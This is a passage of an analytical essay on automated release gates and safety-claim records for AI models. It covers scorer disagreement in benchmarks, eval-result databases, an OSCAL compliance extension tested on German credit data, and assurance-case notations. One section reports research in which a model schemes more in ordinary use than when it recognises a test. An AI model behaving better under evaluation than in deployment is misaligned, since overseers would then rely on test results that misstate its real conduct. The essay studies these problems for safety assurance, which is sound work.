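The two gates agree whenever the evidence is clear, so a demonstration with good data wouldn't show which one a company had built. They differ most in the incentives they create. Suppose a developer's model has a true rate of 3%. If the developer runs the 500 attempts, it has about a 43% chance of contradicting its own claim. If it never runs them, the claim is missing and a lenient gate stays open, so under that gate testing can only hurt the developer.

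Even a strict gate can fail in this way if the programmer is careless. Suppose the software checks that every record in the submissions folder is supported. If the folder is empty, the check will return "true" in most programming languages, because no record fails it. The gate therefore needs its own list of required claims, kept apart from the records, and the developer under scrutiny shouldn't be able to shorten it. Safety-argument notations address how the claims on such a list combine into one argument.

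Closing a gate before release only delays the launch, but closing it on a model that people already use may cut off hospitals or businesses because a date has passed. Srivastava therefore allows five decisions instead of two: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, fix and retest, or stop. To restrict a system while a serious claim is unresolved, the developer needs evidence that a control outside the model blocks that route to harm. Offering the model to only 5% of users wouldn't count, because it limits how many people get hurt without preventing the harm. Managers can still make exceptions, but each one has a named approver and an expiry date, and it doesn't change the state of the claim. The last rule seems especially useful because without it, an override would look like evidence.

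Companies that sign the EU's code of practice already commit to specifying acceptance criteria for severe risks and using them to decide whether to proceed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. But people make that decision, and the commitment doesn't require criteria that a program could test.

Automation adds its own risks. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* warns that someone may copy a threshold into a new setting without checking that it still makes sense there, and that undecided results may pile up in rare cases that few people look at. To avoid the second problem, a company could publish which of its claims have stayed undecided for months.

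### What software can settle

Whether a record deserves trust depends on four separate checks, and a program can complete three of them at most.

Correct form is the easiest thing to check. Software confirms that every required field is present, that `attempts` is a whole number, and that successes do not exceed attempts. This catches many careless omissions, but a record still passes if the developer writes "none" under assumptions.

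The software then checks integrity and timing by recomputing the log's hash, verifying the signature and confirming that the threshold is dated before the test. In Model X's record, those dates are September 1 and September 14, but the developer entered both. They are reliable evidence that the threshold came first only if an outside party received it, or its hash, before September 14. A matching hash also doesn't rule out that the log was false when it was first hashed.

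Software can check the arithmetic more reliably than a tired reviewer by counting the successes in the log, recalculating the bound and comparing it with the threshold. If the log records which template each prompt came from, software can also estimate how much the results cluster by template, which tests part of the independence assumption.

Automated checks don't establish whether the test supports the claim, which Stanford HAI asks policymakers to examine. Srivastava acknowledges this limit in *R-BED*: "The rules check a record, not the world". For example, a developer could run 500 attempts against a network that no attacker could enter, honestly record zero successes and pass every automated check.

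### Whether the test supports the claim

Scoring Model X is easy because a file either leaves the network or it doesn't. Many safety tests instead require judging whether a piece of text is harmful, and evaluators usually give that job to another language model with a set of instructions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much this choice matters.

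The study took five well-known benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer (the judge model, instructions, scale and any examples). It then ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same answer, so any disagreement between scorers on a set of prompts came from the scoring.

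A threshold of 2% or 50% means very little unless the record names the scorer, because scorers can disagree widely about the same answers. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer rated about 97% of answers unsafe, while the StrongREJECT scorer rated about 45% of the same answers unsafe and the JailbreakBench scorer about 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details.

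Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. This comparison is weaker evidence than the raw disagreement because it held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places in the rankings, but one finance model's rank spanned nine positions. Rankings were least stable for models in the middle, where a gate usually matters most.

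They also tested whether benchmarks that use the same name for a harm measure the same thing. If so, two benchmarks' rankings of models on fraud should agree more closely than one benchmark's rankings on fraud and on some other harm. Only 4 of 10 categories passed, all by small margins. Privacy failed badly, with an average correlation of 0.29 between benchmarks and 0.69 between privacy and other harms within a benchmark. A claim that a model "protects privacy" could hold on one benchmark and fail on another, even if every field in both records is correct.

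The study covers fairly small open models and everyday misuse, not the cyber and biological tests behind the biggest release decisions, and it can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions. Its results still support including more detail in the metric field. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want developers to report the judge's version and settings, the scoring prompt, the scale, the threshold and the evidence that the judge is accurate. Software can confirm that these entries exist and detect when one changes, but it can't determine which scorer uses the right definition of harm.

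Other problems lie outside the measurement. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers should have to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts should review the justifications. Without this, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests. Justifying the assumption about proxy tasks, for example, would be demanding, because failure on network B doesn't rule out a break-in if there is any other route into a real company's network, such as tricking an employee by phone.

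A claim record suits this proposal well because it can give each assumption its own line, a named reviewer and a signed verdict. Software can then flag any assumption that nobody has reviewed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the assumption holds.

Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development whenever a developer can't justify its assumptions. Given their doubts about AI systems that act on their own, a strict gate would then block most advanced models, whatever their test results. Readers will disagree about whether this is the right outcome or proof that the standard is too high, but a regulator that makes assumptions part of a gate should know beforehand that it could happen.

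Claims about future models are harder still. A developer that plans to stop training when its tests find early warning signs assumes, among other things, that those signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to react. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to establish this at present. Model X's record avoids the problem by expiring when the model changes, but a test used to decide whether training continues couldn't do the same.

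### Claims that an ability is absent

Many of the most important safety claims are negative, for example, that a model cannot break into a defended network or help a novice make a weapon. Such a claim covers every prompt, tool and technique that anyone within its scope might use. One reproducible success refutes it, but no number of failures proves it, because the testers may not have tried the right thing.

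Tests that models can recognize make the asymmetry worse. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a model behaves differently under test, a claim that it did something remains true, but a claim that it does so less than 10% of the time may not hold. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a 10% threshold, but in 25% of cases in ordinary use, because it behaves better when it seems to be under test. The arithmetic in such a record would still be correct. The paper cites interpretability work in which Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognized an evaluation on about 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Recognizing a test doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior, but a developer can't assume that it didn't.

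Rare harms also require very large samples. An evaluator needs 299 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to put a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the success rate, and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%. If a harm would be catastrophic at a rate of one in 100,000, the evaluator needs about 300,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for the rarest harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

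Clean results are still evidence, which is Kaur's main argument. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts favors the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. Kaur adds that at this rate the clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is true but easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one would also favor the lower rate. One reproduced case would still refute a claim that the model can't produce the output at all.

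The most practical way to support a claim that a model lacks an ability is to use a test that would probably have found it. Kaur suggests checking this by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose a team of expert testers gets dangerous help from capable models 90% of the time and appears to get it from incapable ones 10% of the time. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that a model is incapable by nine. A fixed list of prompts might need thousands of entries for the same effect. These percentages are invented, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the real ones. If the target model recognizes the test and the reference model doesn't, the true factor is smaller.

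In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer treats a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, but a score above 60% as only weak evidence that it has the skill, because real laboratory work is harder than the test. A claim record for such a test would need separate rules for low and high scores, because with a single pass mark, both results would count as equally informative.

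Developers can also replace "cannot" with a specific test result, such as "Ten specialists with 200 hours each and a version of the model without safeguards did not get a working attack." Evidence can support this claim, and an outsider can refute it by examining the logs. But it is much weaker than "cannot", and someone still has to decide whether it is enough for a release.

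## Prototypes that store evaluation results and block releases

Model X's record is invented, but researchers have designed software for parts of such a record. Every Eval Ever stores test results in a common format. An extension of OSCAL, a US government format for security controls, lets software compare a result with a limit and stop a training run if the result fails. Anyone can download both. The Composable Assurance Framework combines scores for separate components into a judgment about a whole system, but its case study is a worked example with no measured results.

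### A common format for results

Every Eval Ever is the community database that Reuel and colleagues used for their survey of missing settings. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe its schema in the paper of the same name. Each record covers one test run of one model and has up to five blocks.

| Block | What the contributor records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, and whether the score comes from a test log or from a paper or leaderboard |
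| Model | The model's name, and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, output limit and, for agents, the tools and test environment |
| Results | Each score, its metric, its possible range and whether lower is better |
| Individual answers (optional) | A linked file with each prompt, the model's output and its score |

A contributor usually starts with a log from a testing program. Converters translate logs from the popular programs HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI into the schema. A validator then checks that required fields are present and have permitted values, and warns about likely duplicates, before a maintainer reviews the record. Few fields are required, so that older, incomplete results can be included. Contributors are generally expected to leave unknown settings blank instead of guessing.

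The converter for lm-eval-harness logs breaks that rule. If a log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer as wrong. This makes the model look worse on a knowledge test, but could make it look safer on a test that counts successful attacks. A database of safety results would have to record missing scores separately from zeros.

Once a maintainer accepts a record, nobody may edit its contents, because other people's analyses may depend on them. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. To retract a record, maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason, but don't delete it. These rules are still a proposal because nobody has yet disputed a contribution. Marking a record as retracted changes the file's hash, so a system that relies on hashes would need to store such marks separately.

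The benefit of keeping conflicting results is clearest with LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model. It scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, when evaluators used HELM, and 48.8 when they used lm-eval-harness. Every Eval Ever accepts both scores and records which program produced each, but its maintainers don't decide which is right. If someone submitted a third score without naming the program, the validator would warn them but still accept it.

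In May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. The model count is probably too high, because the list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, so most of the collection seems to be published scores rather than original logs. More than 98% of the results lack the name of the service that ran the model.

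Original logs are much more useful. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted the official and new results to their format, and compared them answer by answer. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, but in the new run it gave real, though mostly wrong, answers. On another benchmark, the two runs had used entirely different questions. This is probably the most convincing demonstration of any of the three designs, because it found faults in published results. Empty answers would matter even more in a safety test, where a scorer might count them as harmless.

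Every Eval Ever stores results but not safety claims. Its schema has no fields for a threshold, falsifiers or a gate, so Model X's claim would need a second file that links to the result. This division seems sensible because one result can support several claims, and a critic may accept the result but reject a claim based on it.

### A limit that stops a training run

Organizations use the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to document how a computer system meets security requirements, which OSCAL calls controls. The information is stored in linked files. A catalog lists controls, and a profile selects the ones that apply to a particular system. A component definition describes how a product implements them. An assessment plan describes the tests, assessment results record the outcomes, and a plan of action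 tracks repairs. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for US government use, has adopted the format.

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) extend OSCAL to AI by adding 16 properties to each control. They chose the properties mainly to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that score applicants for credit.

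| Purpose | Added properties |
|---|---|
| What to test | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, and whether the target is a dataset, a model or a system |
| When and how to test it | Stage of development, evaluation method, time window, severity, and what to do after a failure |
| Why the control exists | Links to a risk, its treatment, a company policy and an objective |
| Why the limit is acceptable | Justification for the threshold, criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and a record of consultation |

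The threshold justification is a useful addition to the fields in Model X's record, which gives a 2% limit but no reason why 2% is acceptable. But the extension has no property for a statistical rule, so its software compares a single number with the limit without accounting for uncertainty. The extension also has no falsifiers that an outside tester could use.

A compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file. An engineer then adds a few lines to the training script and specifies which data column matches each policy term, such as "age". When the script runs, the software calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and writes an OSCAL results file. It also records hashes of the data and the model, and a list of the installed software.

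The policy determines what happens when a check fails. In monitor mode, the software only logs the failure. In warn mode, it sends an alert and lets the script continue. In block mode, it stops the script. For each failed check, it also opens a risk entry and a repair task.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues confirmed that their results files follow NIST's official OSCAL schema. However, OSCAL programs ignore properties they don't recognize, so a standard tool could accept a file without enforcing its new threshold or blocking rule.

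Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalitica, which develops the software, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. But the code is open source and the main test uses public data, so outsiders can check the work.

That test used a dataset of 1,000 German loans. The policy had three checks on the data before training and two on the trained model.

| Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
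| Balance between good and bad loans | 0.429 | above 0.20 | pass |
| Gender disparity in the data | 0.818 | above 0.80 | pass |
| Age disparity in the data | 0.286 | above 0.50 | fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | 0.70 | pass |
| Gender difference in the model's decisions | 0.012 | below 0.10 | pass |

The software detected the age failure and opened a repair task. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues write that block mode would have stopped training at that point, but they report results for the trained model, so this run evidently continued. The test shows that the software can calculate, compare and document, but it doesn't demonstrate a blocked release, because the gate is on a training script and the model never went to customers.

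They also applied the software to an existing model that labels body parts in CT scans. The software needed no changes to the model's code and produced 37 results, but the paper gives no scores for them.

### Several gender ratios from one dataset

The paper gives two gender ratios for the credit data: 0.818, which passes the 0.80 limit, and 0.787, which would fail it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues present 0.787 as part of a detailed breakdown and don't explain the discrepancy.

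Readers can reconstruct both numbers from the percentages in Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a statistics course page. The page's headings for good and bad credits are swapped, which is clear because the dataset has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. The column that the test uses for gender combines sex and marital status into a code with four groups.

| Code | Penn State's label | Loans | Good loans | Share good |
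|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| 2 | Single men | 310 | 201 | 64.8% |
| 3 | Married or widowed men | 548 | 402 | 73.4% |
| 4 | Women | 92 | 67 | 72.8% |

Dividing the lowest share of good loans by the highest gives 60.0 / 73.4 = 0.818. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online guide, lists this minimum ratio as a common way to summarize disparities across several groups. But the lowest and highest groups here are both men, so the "gender" check passed by comparing divorced men with married men.

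The 0.787 figure comes from treating code 2 as women and the other three codes as men. The paper reports a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. These are the shares of bad loans, 109 of 310 and 191 of 690, so a higher rate is worse. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.787.

A more common calculation gives a third answer. AIF360, a software library for testing fairness, defines disparate impact as the disadvantaged group's rate of favorable outcomes divided by the advantaged group's rate. If code 2 means women and a good loan is the favorable outcome, the ratio is 64.8 / 72.3, or 0.897, which passes comfortably.

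None of these numbers measures gender disparity. Penn State labels code 2 as single men, while the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the dataset, originally labeled it as female. The repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), explains that code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this column. It also dates the loans to 1973–1975 and notes that the sample heavily over-represents bad loans by design.

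The policy file correctly specified gender, but the engineer's mapping introduced the mistake. Venturalitica's *Level 1* tutorial tells engineers to enter `gender="Attribute9"`, the combined column, and describes this division of labor between compliance officer and engineer as a safeguard. But a program can confirm only that Attribute9 exists, and the compliance officer would have needed to know the dataset's history to object to the mapping.

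Even if the column had been right, the claim would have passed only narrowly. One more bad loan among the 50 under code 1 would have lowered the ratio to 0.791, a failing value. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.03, so the claim would be undecided under the careful rule used for Model X.

The age failure is also doubtful. The tutorial describes the check as a ratio for "raw age", which apparently means the software treats each year of age as a separate group. Some of those groups must be very small. If one group had only good loans, a group of seven people with two good loans would be enough to produce a ratio of 0.286. With the five age bands on Penn State's page, the share of good loans ranges from 57.9% for people aged 25 or under to 75.0% for people aged 60 to 64. The ratio is then 0.77, well above the limit of 0.50. Younger borrowers did have worse results,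 but whether the check passes depends on how the engineer groups ages.

The balance check has a similar problem. According to its description in the tutorial, bad loans should make up at least 20% of the data. They make up 30%, but the software reported 0.429, the ratio of bad loans to good ones (300 / 700). A dataset with 18% bad loans would pass with a ratio of about 0.22, even though it would break the rule as written.

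A claim record for a test like this should therefore give the metric name and threshold, define the groups, the favorable outcome and the formula, and link to documentation for each column. A reviewer could then at least see the choices that produced 0.818.

Two settings in the software also affect whether a gate is strict. According to Venturalitica's *API Reference*, the software by default skips checks it can't calculate instead of failing them, but it switches to a stricter mode when it detects an automated build system. Users may also supply metrics they calculated elsewhere, and the gate then confirms only that the number is on the right side of the limit.

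Automatically written reports need checking too. In Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart*, a sample run gives an age disparity of 0.286, but the sample compliance text for the same run gives 0.36. The second number may be left over from an earlier version of the page, but a regulator who received only the text would have the wrong result.

### Combining scores for separate components

Most AI products have several components, and developers often test them separately. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes rules for calculating what those tests imply about the whole product. The basic unit is an assertion with six parts: an identifier for the property, a description, the metric, its value, the evidence and the context. The evidence includes a hash of the component and a link to the test log. An assertion might give an image classifier's accuracy under a particular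 attack as 0.85, with the model type and dataset as context. A separate policy sets the thresholds and acts as the release gate.

Zhao defines three kinds of rule for combining assertions. Propagation rules update an assertion when someone changes a component, such as by adding documents to a database. Aggregation rules combine assertions about components that work side by side. Dependency rules make one assertion valid only if others are.

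The case study follows a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. Its database starts with 8,000 documents and a factual accuracy score of 0.95. The developer adds 2,000 documents with a score of 0.80, and a propagation rule calculates the new score as a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The arithmetic is correct for a document chosen at random, but users don't choose documents that way. If half of their questions lead to the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents they get is 0.875.

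The developer next trains the part of the system that finds documents. Software reads the training log and confirms that the error measure stayed below 0.05 for the last ten rounds. A dependency rule allows performance claims about this component only if that check passed, so a good score from a broken training run can't support a claim. This precaution seems sensible and easy to implement.

Zhao also defines "truthful" with a dependency rule, which requires a certified database and a search component that finds the right document among its top five results more than 90% of the time. These conditions are sufficient in the sample gate, but a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misstate it, so the developer would also need to test the final answers.

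The chatbot then goes into service with a factual error rate of 2%. Some weeks later, monitoring software finds an error rate of 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the software does both. Zhao's abstract describes the framework as blocking deployments that break the policy, but the case study shows a rollback after users have received wrong answers.

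The rollback may not help. In Zhao's story, errors probably rose because users started asking about topics that the database covered poorly. Restoring an older version doesn't change what users ask, and that version may cover those topics no better. A gate that triggers a rollback should first check that the replacement has a current claim of its own.

A more basic problem is that Zhao's rule for combining two models may not be conservative, although Zhao calls it that. In the example, two models that vote have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6. Whether that score is conservative depends on how the pair makes decisions and whether the models fail on the same cases, and the example specifies neither.

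Suppose the scores mean that one model is right on 80% of cases and the other on 60%. The first is wrong on 20% and the second on 40%. If they never fail on the same case, at least one is wrong on 60% of cases, so both are right on only 40%.

| How the pair decides | Worst overlap | Independent errors | Best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right only if both models are right | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Picks one model at random when only one is right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
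| Right if either model is right | 80% | 92% | 100% |

Zhao's rule gives the best possible result when both models must be right, but it is conservative for the other two designs.

Voting among more models doesn't remove the problem. If three models are each right on 60% of cases, all three could be right on the same 40% of cases, with exactly one right on each remaining case. The majority vote would then be right on only 40% of cases, fewer than any of the individual models.

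If a system works whenever all its components work, its success rate is at least 1 minus the sum of their failure rates. For ten components that each fail 1% of the time, this lower limit is 90%, whereas the lowest-score rule gives 99%. The limit is often too pessimistic to be useful, so testing the complete system is better when the developer has the resources. Direct testing matters most for attacks, because an attacker can design an input for the combined system that nobody tried on the separate models.

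Zhao does allow other aggregation rules, and some of the propagation rules require new tests instead of calculations. For example, a developer may know that a dataset contains no personal information, but Zhao wouldn't pass that assertion on to a model trained on the dataset. The model gets a separate privacy score, based on attacks that try to detect which examples were in its training data. For judgments that are hard to measure, such as an ethical review, Zhao proposes a signed statement from an expert, which the gate would require alongside the automated checks.

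The framework also records which assertions depend on which components, so software could recheck only the assertions affected by a change. Zhao expects even a full check to take seconds, but gives no timings.

### Testing the gates themselves

None of the three publications reports that an outside regulator used its software to make a decision, or that a company using it released fewer unsafe models. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would first have to recognize their format, and they leave language models to future work. The evidence for these gates comes from a credit model, a medical imaging model and an invented chatbot, not from release decisions about advanced AI.

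A modest next step would be to test the gates on records with known faults. Researchers could mix sound records with others that contain missing scores, the wrong testing software or a mislabeled column, then count how many faults the gates and human reviewers each catch and how many sound records each rejects. The German credit data would be a good case to include, since the software accepted a column that can't identify anyone's sex and reported a pass on gender. Measuring the effect on releases would take longer, because researchers would need to compare similar developers with and without gates, and serious failures are rare.

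## Notations for safety arguments and tests of their value

A release decision usually depends on several claims, and somebody has to explain why they are enough together. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power do this in a safety case, using notations that show which claim depends on which evidence. Some of these notations are decades old, but there is still little evidence that they make arguments more reliable. Most of the errors that researchers have found in real safety cases are of a kind that a logic checker would miss.

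### From evidence to a top claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a claim in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) as a statement that can be true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents a safety argument as a tree. GSN calls claims "goals" and uses a "strategy" to explain why the author split a goal into smaller ones. Evidence goes at the bottom, and separate boxes hold context and assumptions. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), one type of link means "supported by" and another means "in context of", and authors can mark unfinished parts as undeveloped.

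An invented argument for Model X shows what a release needs beyond the single record about simulated network B.

| Part | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | A typical user of release 3 has at most a 10% chance of breaking into a defended company network |
| Context | General users; standard misuse filter and automatic network defenses on |
| Reasoning | Limit both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts |
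| Subclaim 1 | At most 2% of attempts succeed |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | The claim record for 500 attempts on network B |
| Subclaim 2 | Each user gets at most five attempts |
| Evidence for subclaim 2 | Logs showing that software suspended all 200 test accounts after five attempts |
| Assumption | A real network is at least as hard to enter as network B |
| Doubt | One person could open several accounts |

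Five attempts with at most a 2% chance each give at most a 10% chance overall, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the limit in the logs is per account, not per person. Someone with four accounts would get 20 attempts, which raises the upper bound to 40%. The top claim could therefore be false even if both pieces of evidence are accurate.

Reviewers may want to open such an argument in a different program from its author's. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) cites a comparison of two decades of tools, 32 of which supported GSN. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the Object Management Group, is meant to let tools exchange arguments. As a metamodel, it defines which elements an argument file may contain and how they may connect, roughly as a schema does for a single record. Version 2.0 had no diagrams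 of its own, and Selviandro (2021) set out to provide them in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*.

A developer could keep each claim record in its own file and link the argument to a specific version of the record. If the developer withdrew that version, software could find every argument that relied on it. A shared format doesn't help anyone decide whether subclaim 2 supports the top claim.

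### Recording doubts as defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way to build these arguments. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for reasons to doubt them. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. When a step needs an extra condition, the author adds a side-claim, such as that a list of hazards is complete. Authors must also separate what the evidence measured from the more useful claim they draw from it. For example, the Model X argument uses logs that measured a limit on accounts to support a more useful claim about people.

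A defeater is a recorded reason for doubting part of an argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, such as an outside test in which 5% of attempts succeeded. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as testers having deleted some runs from the log. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the reasoning, such as the concern about multiple accounts.

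In Assurance 2.0, as soon as someone attaches a defeater to a claim, software treats that claim and the claims that depend on it as unsupported until somebody investigates. If investigators refute the defeater, the claim regains its earlier status. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the doubt because the remaining risk is insignificant.

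A confirmed defeater usually removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if people can open several accounts, the argument for the 10% limit fails, but the limit might still hold because real networks could be much harder to enter than network B.

Defeaters resemble falsifiers, but a developer has to name falsifiers in advance, while a reviewer can raise any doubt as a defeater at any time. Reviewers could sometimes turn a defeater into a falsifier. For example, the doubt about accounts might become the falsifier "more than 1% of users have two or more accounts".

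If a strict release gate treats a claim as unsupported whenever an open-ended doubt (a "defeater") is unanswered, a competitor could block a release by submitting a hundred defeaters. A regulator would need to decide who may attach them and how quickly someone must answer them.

### What software can check in an argument

Software can find several kinds of fault without understanding the subject.

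| Fault | How software can find it |
|---|---|
| Missing support | A claim at the bottom of the tree has no evidence, and the author hasn't marked it as an assumption |
| Circularity | The links from a claim lead back to the same claim |
| Broken link | The argument cites a record or edition that doesn't exist |
| Open doubt | A defeater has no answer |
| Invalid logic | The author has translated the claims into symbols, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises |

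Bloomfield and Rushby's software, Clarissa/ASCE, enforces much of this structure. An argument must be connected, have a single top claim and end in evidence, assumptions or other permitted endpoints. But the software doesn't interpret the claims, and it treats every reasoning step as sound until a user attaches a defeater. An argument that nobody has reviewed could therefore look the same as one that reviewers accepted. A claim record would be safer if it listed who had reviewed each step.

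Formal logic doesn't prevent errors caused by ambiguous words. *Formal Assurance Arguments* (Graydon, 2015) gives a short example in the programming language Prolog. The premises are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are adjacent to rivers, and that a thing is adjacent to whatever its kind is adjacent to. From these, Prolog derives that the Desert Bank, a financial company, is adjacent to a river.

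The Model X argument contains a similar mistake. "User" means a person in the top claim and an account in the evidence for subclaim 2. If an engineer used the symbol `user` for both, a proof checker would accept the argument. A checker also can't determine whether a list of hazards is complete, because a missing hazard has no symbol.

Translating claims into logic can introduce errors. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) used the language model Gemini Pro to translate 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements and then back into English. The retranslation matched the original directly for 101 claims and had the same meaning for another 148, but for 36 claims (about 13%) the meaning had changed or disappeared. In one case, "internal and external non-nominal conditions" became "postulated non-nominal conditions".

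At that error rate, an argument with twenty claims would have about a 7% chance of keeping its meaning unchanged, if the errors are independent. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. The comparison can also miss errors, because a model that misreads a claim may translate the misreading back into fluent English.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

Whether better logic checking would help depends on which errors safety arguments contain. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers separately look for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases, then agree on a combined list. Their totals also show how many fallacies both reviewers found.

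| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft in Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Nuclear waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Air traffic management across Europe | 2 pages, mainly GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

One careful reader is evidently not enough to find all the fallacies, since only 8 of the 45 appear on both reviewers' lists. The aircraft case repeated one bad inference 15 times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even if that inference counts only once, the reviewers agreed on 5 of 31, about the same share.

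The argument written as text had the fewest fallacies, and both reviewers found it the most convincing. This is weak evidence against GSN, since the three cases had different authors and subjects, the two European ones were preliminary, and diagrams may make bad reasoning easier to spot. But the comparison shows that engineers can draw a proper GSN diagram and still argue badly.

The most common mistake, with 16 instances, was to support a claim with the wrong reasons. For example, one claim in the aircraft case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four premises supporting it was about validity. The others were that someone had specified various parts of the training. A structural checker would have passed the claim because it had four supporting premises.

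Graydon used these results in a review of 20 papers that proposed formalizing all or part of such arguments. None offered substantial evidence of a benefit. Eleven proposed turning some or all of the content into symbolic, deductive logic, but only one of them tried to show that safety cases contain the errors such logic could catch. It cited Greenwell and colleagues, but Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy they found is strictly formal, meaning detectable from the form of the argument alone. Managers and mechanical engineers may also be unable to read a formalized argument.

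A single researcher selected the papers for this review, which is now more than a decade old. Across the 20 papers, Graydon credited only Rushby with admitting that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing. Even so, the gap in testing has not obviously closed. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that the practical use of defeaters still needed further evaluation.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used a structured notation. Many thought it helped them organize information, but four had negative views, including one who complained of unnecessary additions. The interviews are useful evidence about convenience, but they don't show whether notations help readers catch more errors.

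Controlled experiments with readers would answer that question more directly. Graydon suggested giving volunteers informal and formal versions of the same argument, then measuring their speed and comprehension. A related security engineering study, *Model comprehension for security risk assessment*, compared diagrams and tables of security risks in healthcare and online banking. Participants answered simple questions, and in some cases complex ones, more accurately with tables. The study used risk models rather than safety arguments, but its result is a reason to test a plain table of claims before assuming that regulators need diagrams.

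Language models developed since Graydon's review might well detect that "user" has two meanings, which a proof checker never would. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on reviewing GSN arguments. It found that most performed fairly well but that people still needed to refine the reviews.

Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini Pro search a project report for defeaters. They found many of the same major risks and some different ones. They missed the specific defeater Bloomfield considered most important, although they identified its general class. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because the models may have learned from much of the same text.

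### Combining confidence in several claims

Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. Suppose a reviewer judges each of twenty claims to be 95% likely to be true, which is different from the 95% statistical bound in Model X's record. If the claims are independent, the reviewer should be only about 36% confident that all twenty are true (0.95^20). If they are dependent, this number could be higher or lower.

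| How the twenty claims are related | Confidence that all are true |
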